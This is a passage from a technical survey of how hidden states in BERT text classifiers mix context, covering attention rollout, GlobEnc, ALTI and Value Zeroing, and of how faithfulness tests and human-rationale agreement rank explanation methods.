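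Unlike a gradient, the mixing ratio leaves out the feed-forward step and ignores how changing one word can shift the attention weights on others. In "Not a dull minute.", "not" might affect the state at "minute" mainly by increasing the attention to "dull". A measure that holds the weights fixed would attribute this effect to "dull".

The context that enters a hidden state is mostly local. Brunner and colleagues found that a token's nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although distant words gain influence in later layers. Nothing in the attention mechanism favours neighbours, so BERT must have learned this from text. On average, a hidden state depends on its surroundings somewhat as a text filter depends on its window, but the surroundings have no fixed edge and the pattern may not hold for a particular word. The [CLS] token is an exception because it has no natural neighbourhood.

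### Why a small share can be enough

A token can be easy to identify while supplying little of the state. In the four-token example, write x_i for the embedding at position i and m for the average of the four embeddings. After l layers, the state is

h_i = m + 0.5^l (x_i − m)

The first term is the same at all positions, and the second preserves what is distinctive about the token on a smaller scale. Even after twelve layers, anyone with all four states could recover every embedding exactly by subtracting the average from each state, multiplying the remainder by 2^l and adding the average back.

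If the measured 10.7% is treated as a mixing weight and the other 57 tokens share the rest equally, each of them contributes about 1.6%. If all embeddings also have the same length and are orthogonal, the cosine between the state and its own token is 0.67, compared with 0.10 for each of the others. The token is therefore easy to find, although almost nine-tenths of the state comes from other tokens. Real states contain more disturbance than this example, but the lookup only has to pick the best match from one text.

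This can't explain the whole result, because another token contributes more than the position's own at 30% of positions in the last layer, but the lookup fails at only 7%. The trained map presumably amplifies features that identify the token. Brunner and colleagues likewise conclude that some identity information survives the mixing.

A heatmap should show which word supplied the evidence for the label, but the features that record a word's identity may not affect the class score. Suppose the state at "minute" in "Not a dull minute." has two features. The first records which word this is and has the value 9, all of it from "minute". The second records sentiment and has the value 3, with 0.3 from "minute" and 2.7 from "not" and "dull". If the class weights are 0 and 2, gradient × activation at this position is 6, but "minute" supplied only 0.6 of that.

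A lookup would identify this state as "minute", which supplied 9.3 of its 12 units. Yet a heatmap that assigns the score of 6 to "minute" is 90% wrong. Neither a high identification rate nor a large overall share therefore justifies assigning a deep layer's scores to the words.

### Tracing the mixture back to the words

If positions in a deep layer stand for mixtures, a natural remedy is to work out what went into each mixture and divide the scores accordingly. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, called attention rollout. For each layer, they average the attention weights over the heads to get a table A, mix it half and half with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results for all layers:

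Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I, R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

Each row of R divides one position's final state among the input tokens. The four-token example is rollout with perfectly even attention.

Abnar and Zuidema first tried rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the [CLS] row of R was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, rollout's correlation with input gradients was much lower than on the small model, at 0.13 compared with 0.54.

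Rollout inherits the weaknesses of attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers (64 in BERT-base), many different sets of attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their value vectors, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, although the middle token's share of the attention falls from 60% to 20%. The model computes one definite set of weights, but later layers receive only the output, so another set that gave the same output would not affect them.

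In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that tokens pass on, and the fixed residual share of one half with a share measured for each position. They fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment (SST-2), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detect hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the rank correlation between each method's [CLS] row and gradient × input.

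| What the method multiplies across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
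| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Both corrections help a great deal. The collapse in the fifth row shows how fragile such calculations are. In BERT, each layer's two normalisation steps have a few extreme weights that counteract each other. Modarressi and colleagues suspect that including only one step leaves these extremes uncorrected.

They also compared the traced scores with the vector lengths from layer 12 alone, which treats each position in layer 11 as if it still stood for its word. On SST-2, the correlation was 0.41 without tracing and 0.77 with it. Some of this gap arises because layer 12 alone omits everything that [CLS] had collected in the layers below, so not all of it can be attributed to ignoring context mixing.

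Agreement with gradients doesn't establish faithfulness, however. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tested GlobEnc and their own method, ALTI, by removing words. ALTI multiplies tables across layers as rollout does, but fills them according to how close each token's contribution lies to the layer's output. These are their results for fine-tuned BERT:

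| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | SST-2, sufficiency (lower is better) | IMDB, comprehensiveness | IMDB, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

ALTI ranks words better than Integrated Gradients, although its scores don't depend on the class or the classification head. This is good evidence that tracing can recover which words contributed to the decision. But GlobEnc does worse than Integrated Gradients on all four measures, even though its scores correlate highly with gradients.

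None of these methods follows the whole computation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes rollout as a picture of what attention passes on, not of exactly how the hidden states change. GlobEnc and ALTI leave out the direct effect of the feed-forward step, which is non-linear and so has no exact split among tokens. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) address this gap with Value Zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. The method sets one token's value vectors to zero in a layer and measures how far the layer's output moves at every other position, so the measurement includes the feed-forward step and the residual connection. They report better results than earlier methods on linguistic rationales, probes and faithfulness tests.

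All these methods produce a table with one row per position, but the tests on text classifiers score only the [CLS] row, because that position feeds the classification head. The table's diagonal shows how much of each position comes from its own token. A heatmap of hidden states depends on these diagonal values, but these studies don't summarise them.

### What a whole layer retains

A word's information can also leave its position without leaving the layer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, measured how much of each word a layer retains in total. They add random noise to the word embeddings and look for the largest amounts that leave the layer's output nearly unchanged. If a word tolerates a lot of noise, the layer has discarded most of its information. In the formula, σ_i is the size of the noise on word i, ε is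 the noise itself, Φ(x) is the layer's output and K is the number of features in an embedding:

L(σ) = −Σ_i log σ_i + (1/Kλ) · E‖Φ(x + ε) − Φ(x)‖² / σ_S²

E is the average over random noise. When L is minimised, the first term makes the noise large, while the second penalises any change in the output, scaled by the output's usual variance σ_S². The setting λ balances the two terms.

Guan and colleagues applied this to a BERT classifier with 93% accuracy on SST-2. In their example sentence, the layers discarded words such as "to" and "it" first and "enough" near the end, while "charm" and "memorable" remained in the last layer. The example gives some support to the idea that deep layers keep the words that matter for sentiment.

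Guan and colleagues' measurement doesn't show which positions hold the information about each word, because they joined the states of all positions in a layer into one long vector before measuring. Their result could have been the same if the information from "charm" had moved entirely to the state at "enough". Applying the method to one position at a time would be more useful for heatmaps, and the formula allows it, since they had already applied it to the last [CLS] state alone.

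### Attention or language

Hidden states might be hard to interpret because of language itself, since words depend on context more obviously than image patches do. Text classifiers without attention help show whether language or attention is the cause.

A graph convolutional network for text works on a diagram of the sentence in which lines connect words that are grammatically related. Each layer updates a word's state from its own old state and those of the words connected to it. Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, trained one with two such layers on sentences from medical abstracts, with labels such as "method" and "result". Their layer computes

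H′ = Ã · ReLU(H W)

where H holds the states, W the learned weights, and Ã the connections between words. A parser supplies these connections before the network processes the sentence, and both layers use the same ones.

Because Ã is fixed, Schwarzenberg and colleagues could pass the class score back layer by layer and draw each layer's scores on the original words and connections. In a sentence about 116 randomised patients, the highest scores in the last layer belonged to a state that combined "total", "patients" and "116". The drawing showed how this state had formed at "116" in two steps. To check the method, they deleted connections and found that accuracy fell much faster when they removed those with the highest scores than when they removed those with the lowest.

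These states are mixtures too, so the position "116" doesn't stand for that word alone. Tracing the evidence required the activations as well as the connections. Schwarzenberg and colleagues point out that distributing the last layer's scores according to the connections (Ã) alone would have given undeserved credit to phrases such as "of patients". Unlike in a transformer, each state in this network has few possible sources, and they are known in advance. After two layers, a word can have received information only from words at most two connections away. A transformer computes its connections from the words of each text, and every word is within reach after one layer.

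Guan and colleagues found that the same sentences also produced different patterns in different networks. A convolutional network and a recurrent one, which processes words in order, tended to rely on runs of neighbouring words, while BERT and a smaller transformer relied on several separate pieces of the sentence. Since the networks received the same sentences, the difference must come from the architecture or, for BERT, from pre-training.

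Image transformers are the reverse case, with attention but no language. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout to estimate how much each patch of a photograph contributes to the [CLS] token, with the same half-and-half formula as for text. A patch of sky doesn't change its meaning with context as "dull" does, but attention can still blend it with every other patch. A position in a deep layer of an image transformer is therefore no more certain to stand for its patch than one in a text transformer is to stand for its word. This argument rests on the network's design and doesn't show that image transformers mix patches as much as BERT mixes words in practice.

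The evidence suggests that the comparison with feature maps fails because of attention. Depth adds to the problem, and the text networks that are easy to trace have only one or two mixing layers, so they may be easy to trace partly because they are shallow. Language gives a classifier reasons to combine distant words, as when a negation applies several words later. But BERT also seems to have learned from language to draw mainly on neighbours, which keeps its deep positions more readable than attention alone would make them.

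### What to measure in a fine-tuned classifier

The most detailed figures on how much a position keeps of its original word come from BERT before fine-tuning, and a classifier may differ. Brunner and colleagues ran a small check on two fine-tuned versions by matching each layer's states to those of the layer below. Fine-tuning made tokens much harder to match across the last layer by distance, but hardly affected matching by angle. That fits the design of the [CLS] head, which doesn't use the other positions' last states, so fine-tuning doesn't penalize changes to them.

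Modarressi and colleagues noticed that other positions in their sentiment classifier, as well as [CLS], came to draw on the words that carry the sentiment. This is more troubling for heatmaps. In their example "big fat waste of time.", the state at "time" might contain much of the evidence from "waste". A heatmap of hidden states would then highlight "time", and readers could mistake its smoothness for sensitivity to the whole phrase.

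To settle the question, researchers would have to measure the part of each state that affects the label. DecompX already splits a hidden state into parts h_{i←j}, the portion at position i that comes from input token j. With g_i for the gradient of the class score at that position, the own token's share of the evidence is

|g_i · h_{i←i}| / Σ_j |g_i · h_{i←j}|

In the example with "minute", this share is 0.6 / 6, or 10%, even though the token supplies most of the state. Averaging the share over many texts at each layer would show how deep a layer can be before the heatmap's scores come mainly from other words. It would help to average the highest-scoring positions separately, because they determine what a reader sees.

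A deletion test could then check whether the difference matters. It would compare two word rankings made from the same layer's scores, one that assigns each score to the word at the same position and one that first divides each score among the tokens that supplied it. If dividing the scores makes no difference at layer 7, Hou and Castanon's objection matters little in practice there. If it improves the ranking, the objection holds, and measured division would be a better basis for translation than a language-model head's predictions of which word fits. The test should include a classifier that averages its last states as well as one with a [CLS] head, since only the averaging classifier trains every position's final state.

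Computing time is not a major obstacle. For 256 short texts, Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to compute with gradients how every state depends on every state below it, but only five seconds to run all their vector-based methods together. Running the same measurement on an image transformer of similar size would show how much of the mixing is due to attention and how much to language.

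## Whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used and readers would choose

The mixing of words in deep layers would matter little if heatmaps still highlighted the words that decided the label. Researchers use deletion tests to check this, and they compare the highlights with human rationales to check whether readers would choose the same words. Both tests have flaws that limit their use in choosing between the four views.

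### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

Write f(x) for the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label on the text x, and r for the words that a heatmap ranks highest. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful heatmap should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier labels "A charming and funny film" as positive with a probability of 0.95, and a heatmap ranks the words in the order "charming", "funny", "and", "film", "a". The probabilities in this example are invented.

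| Top-ranked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| charming, funny | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| charming, funny, and | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| charming, funny, and, film | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness averages 0.338 over the four rows, and sufficiency averages 0.005. The first row shows why researchers use both measures. Removing "charming" changes little because "funny" supports the same label, yet "charming" alone is almost enough for the prediction. Sufficiency can be negative, as in the second row, where the classifier is more confident given only the highlighted words.

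A deletion curve plots the probability against the share of words removed. Here it passes through 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50, and ends at 0.50 when no words are left. With straight lines between the points, the area under it is

0.2 × (0.95/2 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50/2) = 0.635

A lower area is better. If the heatmap had ranked "film" second and "funny" third, the probability might still be 0.88 after two deletions. The area would then rise to 0.701, and average comprehensiveness would fall to 0.255.

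Studies differ in how many words they remove to measure comprehensiveness, so scores are comparable only within a study. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) removes at most half of a text, while *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) removes up to 95%.

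### Texts unlike the training data

The example assumes a probability of 0.50 for an empty review, but training a classifier on complete reviews doesn't determine its output for an empty one. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a BERT model that classifies single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, so a word's importance is its own probability minus the probability for the mask token. Training doesn't determine the mask token's probability, so a word with a probability of 0.95 gets an importance of 0.85 if the mask token's happens to be 0.1, but only 0.05 if it happens to be 0.9.

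Earlier critics argued that a falling score is ambiguous, since either the missing information or the strangeness of the text could cause it. Hase and colleagues consider this argument too weak, because for a given trained model, replacing the words certainly changed the prediction. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on texts very unlike that data also depends on its random starting weights and training settings. The same objection applies to the tests, which could rank explanation methods differently for two copies of a classifier that treat real reviews alike but react differently to gaps.

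How words are removed also affects how much accuracy falls. Hase and colleagues trained copies of BERT and RoBERTa from ten random starts on two datasets, then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed words. On film-review sentences, replacing the removed words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. Hou and Castanon's tests of Decoded Grad-CAM both use the mask token and block attention to the removed words.

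Shrinking a word's embedding instead of deleting the word may not show whether the classifier needs it. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to shrink the embeddings of unimportant tokens in DNA sequences. With these soft masks, a classifier identified the broadest biological group with 98% accuracy, compared with 99% on intact sequences. Rounding the masks, so that each token was either kept or removed completely, lowered accuracy to 76%. A shrunken embedding keeps its direction, so the classifier can probably still use it, and the 98% doesn't show that the masked tokens were irrelevant.

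Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which makes texts with gaps a normal input. Each batch contains every text twice under the same label, once complete and once with only 5% to 50% of its words. This improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points on texts with gaps and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points on complete texts. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it also reduced the comprehensiveness that a random search could achieve from 55.8 to 31.6 points, which suggests that part of the original score came from the model's reaction to odd texts.

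The ranking of the methods also changed. Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on standard models for sentence pairs (11.9 against 20.0 points) but worse sufficiency on the retrained models (31.0 against 27.1). A ranking of methods on a standard classifier may therefore partly reflect how that classifier handles gaps.

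The main drawback of this remedy is that it produces a different classifier, so it can't be used to test explanations of a model already in use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) has the same limitation. It proposes fine-tuning with masked words and adds a statistical check of whether masked texts have become normal inputs for the model. Hase and colleagues discuss two alternatives. ROAR trains new models on data with the highlighted words removed, but it can only judge large sets of explanations together. EVAL-X trains a separate model to evaluate explanations, but that model may not behave like the one being explained.

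Even with better inputs, a method can score well on these measures by searching for a high score. Hase and colleagues also tried a random search, which draws sets of words at random, scores each set with the measure itself and keeps the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A method with such a search built in therefore has an advantage over one that computes its heatmap once.

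*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that removes no words, the sequence pointing game. It joins passages from texts of different classes and measures how much of the positive attribution for each class falls on that class's passage. Raw attention highlights the same words for every class, so with two passages it averages exactly 50%. If 70% of it falls on the first passage, it scores 70% for one class and 30% for the other. The joined texts are unusual too, though each passage is real. The game also doesn't test whether a method picked the right words within a passage.

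### Rankings in independent comparisons

Attribution methods can disagree completely about a word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film-review sentence in which the length of the gradient gives "eastwood" the highest score, gradient × input and LIME give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that BERT had linked certain names to a label would not know which method to trust.

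Papers that introduce a method rarely settle such disagreements. Han and colleagues, for example, report that Contrast-CAT led the second-best method by an average factor of 2.25 on a logarithmic version of their deletion test, but by only 1.03 when the lowest-ranked words were deleted first. Comparisons by researchers who are not promoting their own method are more useful, but most cover only methods that score the input.

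An early one is by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They then scored each method on faithfulness, agreement with human rationales and three other properties. Gradient methods came first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers reduced each word's many numbers to one. These are the average scores for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1:

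| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, mean of the products | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient × input, length of the vector of products | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words, but the mean is the sum divided by 768, so it ranks words exactly as the sum does. A more likely reason is that the length ignores signs, so positive and negative products no longer cancel. This result counts against the argument that gradient × activation is the natural way to weight hidden states. The sum stays the same when the features are rescaled, yet it did much worse here than the length, which lacks that property. Wang and colleagues also used the sum, and gradient × input had the lowest comprehensiveness of six methods on all three of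 their datasets. Both results concern input embeddings, so they don't show how the two versions compare in deeper layers.

The choice of faithfulness measure can also reverse the ranking of methods. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. They used two deletion curves and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which disturb parts of a word's vector instead of removing the word. The table shows five of the methods, and its last column gives their agreement with human rationales. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input.

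| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | Area under masking curve (lower is better) | Area under dropping curve (lower is better) | Agreement, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.956 | 0.295 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.882 | 0.295 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.891 | 0.294 |
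| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.488 | 0.920 | 0.294 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 | 0.316 |

Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures, but in their table plain gradients score best on both soft measures and worst of all eight methods on the dropping curve. The scores within several columns differ so little that the order may be due to chance, and the table includes neither margins of error nor scores for a random baseline.

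How the methods compare also depends on the dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß tested existing methods on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology. Integrated Gradients scored higher than LIME on comprehensiveness for the abstracts (0.538 against 0.406) but lower for the reviews (0.484 against 0.603). The model can have an even larger effect. Wang and colleagues converted BERT into a model without constant terms, whose layers respond strongly only when an input closely matches their weights. On IMDB reviews, the comprehensiveness of gradient × input rose from 18.3 for ordinary BERT to 61.7 for the converted model, while that of Shapley values fell from 58.3 to 36.0.

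Wang and colleagues included DecompX in their results for ordinary BERT, and they had no reason to favour it because they were promoting their own converted model. DecompX scored 52.2 for comprehensiveness on news articles, 57.9 on film reviews and 44.9 on hate speech, while Shapley values scored 44.0, 58.3 and 44.9. This is good evidence that hidden states can yield faithful word scores, but only after a method has traced their contents back to the words.

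*Learning to Explain* has the broadest comparison of methods that weight hidden states by the class score. Its own method is not an independent entry, but its baselines include CAM, Grad-CAM and AttCAT. It measures only agreement with human rationales, as an F1 score, on sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
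| Random scores | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| CAM | 0.243 | 0.355 | 0.332 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| AttCAT | 0.280 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |

Grad-CAM is the best of the 12 established methods on HateXplain but no better than random scores on SST-2. On CoLA, random scores beat all 12 methods, but the differences mean little because there are only 161 test sentences and the margins are about 0.055.

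*Learning to Explain* describes its Grad-CAM as using the last hidden layer of a [CLS] classifier. The standard Grad-CAM formula averages gradients over positions, so words other than [CLS] still get scores in that layer. If the classifier's head is linear, these scores amount to applying the head to each last hidden state, as Abbasi and colleagues did. If *Learning to Explain* used the standard formula, the two studies together show how far faithfulness to the model and agreement with readers can diverge, because on film-review sentences such scores ranked words more faithfully than chance but agreed with people no better than chance.

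### Agreement that training can produce

Annotators mark the words that support the label in their own reading, so an explanation method can match them by reflecting ordinary language use. For example, a dictionary of emotional words would highlight "charming" in any review, even for a classifier with random weights. Its highlights might agree well with the annotators' choices, but they contain no information about the classifier.

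Readers also don't always agree on which words to choose. *Learning to Explain* reports agreement coefficients of 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.46 for HateXplain, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For hate speech in particular, there is no single set of words that readers would choose.

*Learning to Explain* nevertheless argues that agreement with people is a more principled criterion when the stakes are high, partly because removing words produces unnatural texts. That is a fair criticism of deletion tests, but agreement measures whether readers would choose the highlighted words, not whether the model used them. The paper's network learned to predict human rationales from a classifier's attention weights, using only cases the classifier got right. It scored 0.473 on HateXplain, higher than every established method. If the classifier made a mistake for a strange reason, a network trained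 this way could still highlight the words a person would have used.

In one of its experiments, a version of the network trained on hidden states instead of attention weights scored lower than the full network on SST-2 (0.352 vs. 0.398), CoLA (0.198 vs. 0.468) and HateXplain (0.334 vs. 0.473). Each version was trained on two tasks and used to explain the third, so the lower scores may mean that the relevant features of hidden states differ between tasks, not that hidden states contain less information about what people would mark.

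Training can also make the classifier itself produce human-looking explanations. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned BERT with a second objective:

total loss = classification loss + α × mismatch

The mismatch is the average squared difference between one head's attention from [CLS] and the words that annotators had marked, and α was 10. Compared with ordinary BERT, they report:

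| Measure | BERT attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Agreement of the word ranking (AUPRC) | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |

Overlap quadrupled, while comprehensiveness fell slightly and sufficiency improved. The ranking of words agreed with annotators slightly less than before, so even the gain in plausibility depends on the measure. Eilertsen and colleagues found that any attention head in layers 6 to 11 worked about as well. Almost any head can apparently be trained to mark the expected words, regardless of how the rest of the model uses them, so the highlighting is hard to accept as an explanation of the decision.

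Brinner and Zarrieß's results show a clearer difference between the two criteria. On the biology abstracts, a model trained on human rationales agreed best with annotators, with an AUPRC of 0.557, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.396. Shapley values had a lower AUPRC, 0.309, but a higher comprehensiveness, 0.587.

Their own classifier produces its label and rationales in one pass and learns without human markings. During training, it blends the unselected words into blank embeddings and checks whether the selected words still lead to the correct label. It then blends out the selected words instead and checks that the label loses support. On film reviews it had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.851, and the best agreement with human rationales of any method trained without human markings, 0.567. So faithfulness and plausibility can improve together, though the training objective closely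 resembles the faithfulness test. The classifier also spreads each word's score to its neighbours because annotators tend to mark long passages, so some of its resemblance to human rationales comes from that design choice.

### A test with planted words

To compare the four views, researchers need texts for which they know what the model used. Bastings and colleagues create such texts by adding special tokens that determine the label, whatever the other words suggest, and enlarge a real dataset by 20% with them. In the simplest version, each class has its own token. In another, the token counts only if a second token is present. In the hardest, the order of two tokens determines the label.

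Two checks confirm that the model relies on the cue. On new texts with planted cues, BERT was always at least 99.7% accurate, while a model trained on the original data was 50% accurate. The researchers can then measure what share of a heatmap's top k words are cue words, where k is the number of words in the cue, and how many of the top-ranked words they must include to find the whole cue. For a two-word cue in a text of 20 words, random scores would get 10% on the first measure and 14 words on the second. Bastings and colleagues found that some popular versions of standard methods did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well for BERT.

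Such cues are more reliable than most real evidence. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead used actors' names in film reviews, linking each name to one label in about 0.3% of the training texts. Inserting a name linked to the wrong label lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 33 points on average. They swapped activations between texts and found that the first feed-forward step processed the name at its own position. A few attention heads in the last two layers then carried the result to the position that produces the label. This route explained 57% to 69% of the effect.

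Much of the evidence from a name apparently stays at the name's position until late in the network, which is encouraging for heatmaps of hidden states. But a name works as a cue without context, so a test that used only single-word cues would make context mixing look less harmful than it is for phrases such as "not a dull minute".

No published study seems to compare raw, weighted and decoded scores in this way. A suitable test could go as follows:

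1. Fine-tune one BERT classifier on reviews with planted cues, some of one word and some of two words whose order matters. Include texts with gaps, so that deletion tests are also meaningful.
2. Add decoy words that are as rare as the cues but appear equally often under both labels.
3. At every layer, compute raw scores (vector length and similarity to [CLS]), gradient × activation, and the same weighted scores after decoding.
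4. Choose the best layer for each method on one set of texts and report results on another.
5. Compare them with attribution to the input embeddings, with random scores, and with heatmaps from a copy of the model whose layers have random weights.

The cues should be ordinary words from BERT's vocabulary. Bastings and colleagues mostly used new tokens, which a pre-trained language-model head could not decode, so translation would fail for a trivial reason. Names would suit decoding better than words inserted at random, because the head predicts which words fit the context. Rare words often have long embeddings, so a map of vector length might find the cues simply because they are rare. The decoys and the randomised copy guard against this error.

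| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Hidden states can be read directly | Raw scores find the cues about as well as input attribution does, and skip the decoys |
| They explain once weighted by the class score | Raw scores highlight decoys too, while gradient × activation finds the cues below the last layer |
| They must first be translated | In deep layers, weighted scores drift to other words, and decoding at the same layer brings them back to the cues |
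| They show what a model holds, not why it decided | A probe can detect the decoys, raw scores highlight them, and no hidden-state score beats input attribution |

The second and third views differ most on two-word cues in the middle layers, where the model has probably combined the words but the [CLS] state may not yet contain the result. If gradient × activation still highlights both cue words there, decoding has little to correct. If it highlights a neighbouring word and decoding does not return the score to the cue words, the objection to untranslated heatmaps is right, but the language-model head does not fix the problem.
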